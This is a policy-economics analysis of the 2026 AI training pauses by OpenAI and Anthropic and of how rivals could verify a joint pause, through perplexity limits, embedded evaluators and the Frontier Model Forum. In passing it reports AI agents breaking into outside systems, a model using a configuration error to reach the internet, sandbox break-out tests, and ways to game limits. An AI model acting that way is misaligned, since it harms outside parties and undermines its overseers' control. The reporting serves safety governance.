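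The market could become more like one if AI starts to improve itself quickly and a small lead becomes permanent. Developers would then have fewer future rounds in which to punish a rival that broke a pause, and more to gain by breaking it. But if the models were also becoming more dangerous, S would rise too. An agreement that works now could fail later or become easier to keep, depending on which changed faster.

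## What the pauses and withheld models of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training or withheld models several times in 2026, and these decisions are the first real evidence of what a developer loses by holding back. Most followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems or otherwise went beyond their instructions. Neither company has said much about how much money it lost, so outsiders have to estimate the losses from release dates, rankings and share prices.

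### OpenAI's two pauses

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never stopped any part of its AI development over safety before the summer of 2026. Immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before letting that work restart. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company also slowed work on its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said its largest planned run was still on hold.

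The pause covered only the latest models intended for release, while other research and work on customer products continued. Many projects involving Astra were still waiting on 18 August, but OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, so the delay probably fell mainly on capabilities research. The company wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web reported that OpenAI expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Any lost sales would therefore have come well after the pause, when their cause would be hard to identify.

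The 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring applies only to the computing it monitors, and the company did not say what share of its total that was. If the share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the total, which over a year is about 18 days' worth of the company's computing. That would be more than the company lost to the pause, which lasted 14 days and left much of the hardware free for other work. Nolan reports that Anthropic has built a similar system, so OpenAI's closest rival bears at least some of the same overhead.

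The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it lasted 11 days, so it began around 20 September. The public learned of it on 25 September, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again.

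OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival relying on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused. It is unclear whether the large run on hold since August restarted at the same time.

This pause was shorter than the first but went further. It stopped internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models as well as reinforcement learning, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Researchers therefore also lost the help of their best models. OpenAI used some of the time to test its restricted environments by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's defences and another in Brotli, a widely used data compression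 tool. These discoveries are part of S, the safety value of a pause.

On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. For a few days the company was holding back both its training and its newest product, so the costs of the two are difficult to separate.

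### Anthropic's withheld model and delays

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected partners access instead. The model could carry out complex and potentially harmful computer tasks by itself. OpenAI soon took a similar approach and offered a model to vetted partners, according to the news site gentic.news. If so, many customers who could not get Mythos Preview could not buy OpenAI's equivalent either, so withholding the model cost Anthropic less business than if it had acted alone.

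Anthropic's summer pause was narrower than OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that for several weeks the company stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly paused its own. By 1 September most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

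Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features while the 150 or so reassigned engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. Customers may have noticed this part of the company's response sooner. Each reassigned team had to meet security targets before it could return to its usual work.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, relying on the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's release schedules could diverge as both companies prepared to sell shares. Their training pauses probably overlapped, however, since Condon dates OpenAI's to July and Anthropic's followed incidents reported late that month.

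Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then. Its current models stayed on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), although Eadicicco reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

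The company is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety work. It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely. If they stay there, their absence could slow capabilities research for longer than the six-week delay and eventually set the company back more than the delay does.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He argues that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but about 15% of a nine-month lead over a Chinese one.

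Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether Anthropic was making a real sacrifice. One asked whether it had already finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. In that case, its hardware would stay busy and it would lose little. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

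### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX are not known to have paused training in the same months. Some of their employees and SpaceX's Musk had spoken in favour of pacing, but this did not commit the companies to stopping anything. Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, so developers besides OpenAI and Anthropic also had a reason to stop. Yet at the start of September Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal a pause.

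These companies may have slowed down privately, as Anthropic did for weeks in the summer. If they did not, only one of OpenAI's four largest American rivals matched its summer pause, and only partly. With the earlier invented figures of F = 10 and R = 90, a full match by one rival in four would lower the cost from 100 to 77.5.

In September, OpenAI could not expect the US government to stop its rivals either. Condon reports that Donald Trump, asked about AI safety after meeting China's president that week, said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

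### Signs of a competitive loss

The rankings show little sign that the pauses did lasting harm. On 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and these are the only two developers known to have paused. In September Karpf had already described Anthropic as winning, so OpenAI's second pause does not seem to have changed the order of the top two.

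OpenAI also recovered quickly from its delayed release. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in the ranking 50 days after the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers therefore did not have to wait long for a newer model, although a rival could still have won some of them in the meantime.

However, a November ranking may be too early to show the full effect of a summer pause. OpenAI had said the effects would appear in later releases, and Anthropic's postponed model had not begun pretraining. OpenAI might also have taken first place if it had trained without interruption. The ranking covers only released models, so it cannot show whether a rival gained ground with unreleased ones.

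Sales figures are also hard to interpret. The nine-point rise in Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers came soon after the company withheld Mythos Preview, and Karpf notes that by September Anthropic had also made a profit for two consecutive quarters. Anthropic grew despite withholding its best model, but it might have grown faster with Mythos Preview on general sale.

Anthropic's restraint did not seem to put investors off. The company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Buyers could have known by then about the summer pause and Amodei's call for a slowdown, but they probably did not know that pretraining was late, since Amodei announced this only on 30 November.

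The delay alone would not explain why the shares rose 7% or 8% that morning. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, postponing all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks would lower their value by about 1.1%. Investors may have thought that better security would prevent a costly accident, or that rivals would slow down too. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption, so investors may also have been relieved when Amodei's essay said that no incident had caused the delay.

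Evidence about how pauses affect staff retention is even weaker, but some of it favours pausing. Several people responsible for safety and ethics had recently left OpenAI when it announced its summer pause, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the pause saved OpenAI some of the cost of replacing staff.

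### What the three views can take from 2026

No joint pause happened in 2026, so the first view's main prediction, that a lab loses little by pausing when every rival does the same, remains untested. Comparing OpenAI's two pauses comes closest to a test. Anthropic was also holding back some training during the first pause but had resumed most of it by the second, so OpenAI was then closer to pausing alone.

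OpenAI's descriptions of the two pauses fit the first view. In August it wrote about expense and delays to research, which are mostly own costs. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though this claim also supported their case for shared rules. That pause also coincided with the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and the loss of internal use, and either could have raised its cost.

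Pauses at different times can also partly cancel each other out. Suppose two developers start level and each loses a day of progress for every day it pauses. One pauses for 25 days in summer and autumn, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses. The other pauses for 42 days from November, as Anthropic is doing with pretraining. The first developer is 25 days behind in October but 17 days ahead in January. This is only a rough illustration, because the real pauses covered different kinds of training, but a rival that pauses a few months later can lose much of the lead it gained, though it may keep the customers it won.

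The companies' security work gives some support to the second view, that even a joint pause is expensive. OpenAI would have had to rebuild its research environments and pay for monitoring even if every rival had stopped, and Anthropic would still have taken engineers away from new features. But many of these costs came from the incidents, and the companies would have had to repair their security even without pausing training. To estimate a pause's own cost, we would need to know how much more they lost by stopping training during the repairs, which neither company has published.

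Supporters of the third view can fairly point out that two developers stopped some of their training and stayed at the top of the market, which counts against any claim that a two-week pause is ruinous. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that losing first place would not end a company's influence over safety. Amodei concedes that a company that has fallen behind can still encourage others to adopt better practices, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz is also cautious about Amodei's claims of commercial sacrifice. He thinks Amodei's company sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice. Forced decisions are little evidence of what a company would sacrifice voluntarily.

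These events support the third view much less if safety requires a long pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. We can't estimate the cost of such a pause by multiplying the cost of an 11-day one, because losing 11 days may not change the developers' ranking, but losing a year could move the leader to last place.

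Anthropic's delay to pretraining should eventually provide better evidence than the earlier pauses, because it lasts longer and the company says no accident prompted it. But OpenAI's interruptions will complicate the comparison, and the model's release date will also depend on how well the rest of its training goes.

### How withholding differs from pausing

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up sales more than its lead over competitors, because it can usually still use the model for research. Pausing training reduces the lead more than sales, since the developer can go on selling its existing models but gets its next one later.

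Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $300 million a month and make its developer's researchers 25% faster. If the developer uses the model internally but withholds it from customers for two months, it loses up to $600 million in sales, but its researchers do work that would have taken two and a half months with the old model. If the developer instead releases the model and pauses training for two months, it collects the $600 million but falls up to two months behind a rival that keeps training.

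Withholding a model may even protect its developer's lead. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and a developer whose model is on general sale has to try to prevent this. When only a few partners can use the model, rivals have far fewer answers to train on.

The cost of withholding a model still depends on rivals, mainly because customers have less reason to leave if competitors restrict their models too. Even then, each company loses the sales it would have made outside its group of vetted partners.

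Withholding a model does little to slow research because work inside the company continues largely as before, but this also limits how much withholding can improve safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so keeping it from customers for longer would not have prevented the break-in. Withholding can provide a lot of protection against misuse by customers, but a developer worried about losing control of a model also has to restrict its own use of it.

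The decisions of 2026 restricted sales, internal use and training in different combinations.

| Decision | Sales | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | Selected partners only | Could continue | Could continue |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Existing models stayed on sale | Restricted where models could run code or reach the internet | Two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models; largest run on hold |
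| Anthropic's summer pause | Existing models stayed on sale, but new features came later | Some testing stopped | Higher-risk reinforcement learning stopped for several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Existing models stayed on sale | Stopped for the most advanced models | Stopped for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release delayed | Could continue after the September pause | Could continue after the September pause |
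| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Current models stayed on sale | Could continue | Next pretraining run at least six weeks late |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No restriction | No use in research to improve later models | Could continue with older models' help |

Under the last of these, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. It can sell the model in the meantime, so this is almost the reverse of withholding. The company describes the wait as an experiment. Amodei has proposed that the industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

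The time lost by waiting depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a model makes researchers 25% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back about three days, because they spend 14 days on work that would have taken about 11 with the model. If it makes them twice as fast, the same wait sets them back seven days, and a 90-day wait would set them back 45. Keeping the promise will therefore delay them more if AI takes over more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks a speed limit will matter most.

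Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations once it is improving itself, which would make the waits add up to 84 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research during its wait, Anthropic would lose 42 days of progress to a rival that never waited, which is the same length as Anthropic's current delay to pretraining.

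## Which rivals must match, and whether their compliance can be checked

A joint pause removes the competitive disadvantage of pausing only if every relevant rival takes part and none secretly continues development. Which rivals are relevant depends partly on how long the pause lasts. A competitor four months behind cannot take the lead during a two-week pause, but it could during a six-month one.

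For a pause of a few weeks, the rivals that matter are mostly the other leading American developers, which Amodei believes are rarely more than a few months apart. For a longer pause, Chinese developers matter too. Some customers may switch to a cheaper model that is nearly as good, even before a rival takes the lead. But many of them might have switched anyway, and R should include only the sales lost because of the pause.

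### The gap behind the leaders

Many of the followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis' benchmark scores to calculate how far these models trail the best closed models on public sale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill, and the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

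These figures compare released models, so they probably understate the leaders' advantage. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI has an internal model whose pretraining is well ahead of GPT-6.2's. Chinese developers may have unreleased ones too, but American companies have recently been holding back some of their best models.

Chinese developers also have less computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The comparison suggests that Chinese developers would struggle to keep up their speed without leaders to learn from, though it covers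 only two sites and not either country's total capacity.

### How long a joint pause can last

Suppose the leading developers all pause while outsiders keep going. If the outsiders are L months behind and work at a share s of their normal speed, then after a pause of T months

**remaining lead = L − sT**

The table counts four weeks to a month and uses Raschka's three-month gap, then the middle of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity.

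| Length of joint pause | 3-month lead, outsiders at full speed | 3-month lead, outsiders at half speed | 6.5-month lead, outsiders at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.5 months | 2.75 months | 6 months |
| 6 weeks | 1.5 months | 2.25 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | None | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | Outsiders 3 months ahead | None | 0.5 months |

If outsiders don't slow down, a six-week pause halves a three-month lead and a three-month pause ends it. This assumes that outsiders progress as fast as the leaders did before the pause, which slightly overstates their speed. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Open-weight reasoning models gained about 13.3 points a year, against 16.6 for the best models of any kind. At those rates, outsiders three months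 behind would need about 3.7 months to catch up, so the leaders could pause for roughly three weeks longer before losing their lead.

Outsiders may slow down further once the leaders stop, because some of their progress comes from copying. In Gan's model, described earlier, a follower with less computing power than the leader took much longer to catch up once the leader stopped, and China's shortage of chips probably puts its developers in that position. The slowdown would not be immediate, because a developer that pauses normally keeps selling its existing models, and followers can keep training their own models on the answers. They would run out of things to copy only as they caught up with the leaders' released models.

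A pause by American developers alone can therefore last a few weeks, and perhaps a few months, without much risk from China. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research. Getting that much time would require China to slow down too, or the United States to hold its developers back in some other way.

### The American and Chinese governments

Neither government has agreed to slow down. Condon reports that Trump said in September the US would not be "putting on brakes", explaining that it was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way. According to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury secretary Bessent believes the US cannot pause because China would not, and he said earlier that month that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

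Trump's claim weakens Bessent's argument, because if the US is far ahead, it can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. Bessent's objection is much stronger against a pause of a year, or one with no end date. Mowshowitz similarly replies that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

The main alternative is to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Amodei wants the US to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In the formula, export controls lower s, so the same lead allows a longer pause. They may also make China less willing to join a pause, particularly if it thinks the US would use the time to strengthen its own position.

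The two governments have agreed on some smaller steps. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. They also set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. None of these terms limits training or lets either country inspect the other's developers.

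Bessent may be right that China would not pause, but there is little evidence. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. If China's leaders believe this, they may prefer a joint pause to winning the race, as in an assurance game. But publishing an essay falls far short of offering to stop, and leaders who fear AI could still want to build it first.

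### How good the evidence has to be

A conditional commitment is less useful when it is harder to confirm that rivals are complying. Suppose developer A promises to pause if it can confirm that developer B has paused, and B has a 60% chance of pausing. If A can confirm a real pause only half the time, its promise takes effect 30% of the time. If A can never confirm one, its promise never takes effect and gives B no reason to pause.

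Under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. A rival that wants Anthropic to slow down therefore has to provide evidence about itself, or let someone else provide it.

The assurance game gives a rough idea of how good the evidence has to be. In that game, A should pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. Suppose A starts out 50% sure, and an inspector then reports that B has stopped. Assume the inspector always clears an honest developer but misses some secret training runs.

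- If the inspector misses 60% of secret runs, a clean report raises A's confidence to only 63%, and A keeps racing.
- If the inspector misses 20%, A becomes 83% sure and pauses.

The inspector has to catch more than half of secret runs for a clean report to change A's decision. If A starts out only 25% sure that B is complying, perhaps because B is in a hostile country, the inspector has to catch more than five in six. American developers may therefore be able to rely on checks among themselves that would be too weak between the US and China.

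In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect evidence helps only if someone can use it to punish cheats.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

Developers also need to agree on what to measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers base shared limits on measurements including perplexity, a prediction score they calculate after pretraining and before later training.

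A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its score is

**log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N**

A lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the right token, and a score of 0.69 to about 50%.

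OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematics problems once scores had fallen to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of checking models to become less reliable in that range.

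Pachocki chose perplexity mainly because most surprising new abilities have come from better prediction. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop developers before they reach abilities that nobody has thought to test for. The score also means the same thing however much of the research AI has done, whereas a limit on computing can become less effective as AI helps developers get more from the same hardware.

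Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

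Publishing the scores was a small test of whether rivals would match OpenAI's disclosure. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Disclosure is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, so Anthropic's response is only weak evidence that rivals would also match a pause.

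The two companies' scores are not directly comparable, because each tests its models on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 700 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first scores 0.70 and the second 0.56, so the second appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Developers could fix this by testing on the same text and averaging over characters instead of tokens. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

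Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that it misses what a model learns after pretraining, particularly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index, at 137 against 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技 points out in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

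Kaplan also argues that the score is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the model predicted the test text worse without becoming less useful. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be brilliant at everything else. Secret test questions, the usual defence against cheating on benchmarks, would not help much, because they stop developers from making a weak model look strong, whereas a developer near a limit wants a strong model to look weak. An inspector would have to examine how the developer trained the model. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

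Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Badly designed training tasks can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of tasks and has found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the overall open-weight rate (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit could slow progress by about half at most.

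Half-speed progress would at least let the leaders stay ahead of outsiders for longer. When Ivanov's figures are combined, a three-month lead over rivals that face no limit would last almost eleven months, compared with 3.7 months under a complete stop. But the leaders would still compete with each other even if all of them obeyed the limit. A developer that was best at pretraining would fall behind one that was best at reinforcement learning, so part of R would remain even with m at 1.

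Developers could also find better training methods out of sight while the limit held and use them all at once when it rose, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, makes a similar objection and prefers limits on computing or mandatory delays before developers use new models. Kaplan would keep perplexity as a measure but also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would cover more of the danger but give rivals more to check and argue about.

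### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone has to look inside a company to confirm that it has paused, since tests of its released models cannot show whether it is training another. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

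The idea has precedents in banking and nuclear power, where outside inspectors work on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials in AI. In March one evaluator from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

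Both companies have since let in more evaluators.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with six people on site; also SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Ongoing for METR | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR | Limited to what each assessment needs |
| Control over reports | Anthropic can remove confidential information but cannot veto METR's publication | OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

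Six independent evaluators arrived at Anthropic in October (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). OpenAI announced its arrangements in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic, which offered evaluators access like an employee's. Executives at other companies have not yet gone as far. Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed general support, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cites a post by Hassabis. None of these companies is a Chinese developer.

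OpenAI's evaluators are not checking compliance with a pause. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own alignment tests. METR's work comes closest to checking a pause, because it will examine saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Such records could help show whether training had continued, but only for the run METR is allowed to see.

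Still, rivals would need to know little about each other. An evaluator could answer a question such as "Has this company done any frontier training since 1 November?" without revealing how the company trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for using evaluators. The company considers its computing and training details too sensitive to publish, but it can show them to outsiders who publish their conclusions. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so with enough access it could tell each company whether the other had stopped frontier training. Competition law, discussed in the next section, restricts what the companies can tell each other directly.

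In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, but without the evidence, competitors cannot check METR's reasoning for themselves.

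Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection matters less for a joint pause, because an evaluator does not need the power to stop Anthropic if its job is to tell rivals whether Anthropic has stopped. Rivals could also treat an evaluator's sudden loss of access as a warning. Staffing and independence matter more. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends using several organisations with different expertise and banning payments that depend on their findings. Evaluators could also disagree in public, which would give rivals a better idea of how certain the conclusions were.

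Even a well-staffed team of evaluators at a company's offices can miss training that happens elsewhere. The company might rent computing under another name or have a partner do the work. Records from chip suppliers and data centres would help to detect such training, particularly large runs, which are hard to hide from the companies that provide the hardware.

### What undetected cheating costs

Suppose a developer's four relevant rivals all promise to join its two-month pause, with F at 10 and R at 90 as before. If they all keep their word, the pause costs the developer 10. The cost rises to 32.5 if one rival secretly carries on, and to 55 if two do. The developer may learn of the cheating only when its rivals release better models.

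A small chance of cheating by each rival adds up. If each of the four has an independent 10% chance of cheating, there is a 34% chance that at least one will, and the expected cost is 19. If one cheating rival could do as much damage as all four, because customers would all move to the best model, the expected cost rises to about 41.

Fast detection removes much of this cost. If R builds up evenly over the two months, and the developer discovers any cheating after two weeks and resumes training, its expected cost in this last case falls from 41 to about 18. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously but publish detailed reports at least quarterly, so a two-month pause could begin and end between reports. For urgent concerns, they consider ways to alert the company's managers, its board or a government. A joint pause would therefore need a quicker way to inform rivals.

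Late disclosure can harm rivals even when no company breaks an agreement. OpenAI resumed training in October and didn't disclose it for three weeks. That broke no agreement, but a rival waiting for OpenAI to resume would have lost those three weeks.

Evaluators also have to avoid false alarms, since a developer that wrongly suspects a rival may resume training and end the pause for everyone. Suppose the checks wrongly accuse each honest rival in 5% of weeks. With four rivals and an eight-week pause, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. At 1% a week, it is still 28%. Developers would therefore need to agree in advance on how long to investigate an alarm before anyone resumes training. A longer investigation makes it less likely that a mistake ends the pause, but it also gives a real cheat more time.

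## Coordination through the Frontier Model Forum, competition law and legislation

Evaluators may be able to tell developers whether their rivals have paused, but the rivals would first have to pause, whether by individual choice, by agreement or because a law requires it. The leading developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that could host an agreement. But American competition law makes such agreements risky, and Congress has not passed a law requiring a pause.

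### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety practices and information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists board members from all six companies. The executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to that board. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund the organisation and it does not lobby.

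The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. By the lowest estimate, OpenAI used $4 million of computing to investigate its break-in at Hugging Face, more than the Forum's 2025 revenue.

Most of the Forum's work is guidance. It has published reports on testing models for dangerous abilities, setting thresholds, adding safeguards and using outside assessors. One brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on how much biological capability a model can have before it may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. A joint pause would need a shared trigger of this kind, but the brief does not commit anyone to stopping. The Forum's more recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's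 safeguards. The public can comment on the framework until 21 December 2026.

All the members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and "capabilities of concern", including the ability to help make weapons or to act autonomously. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had exchanged all three kinds of information under arrangements designed to comply with competition law. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with developers that aren't members.

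A developer could use this agreement to warn its rivals that a new model had a dangerous ability, and some might then decide to stop. But to match a pause, a rival would need to know the developer's training schedule and when it had paused and would resume, and the agreement's categories do not include that information.

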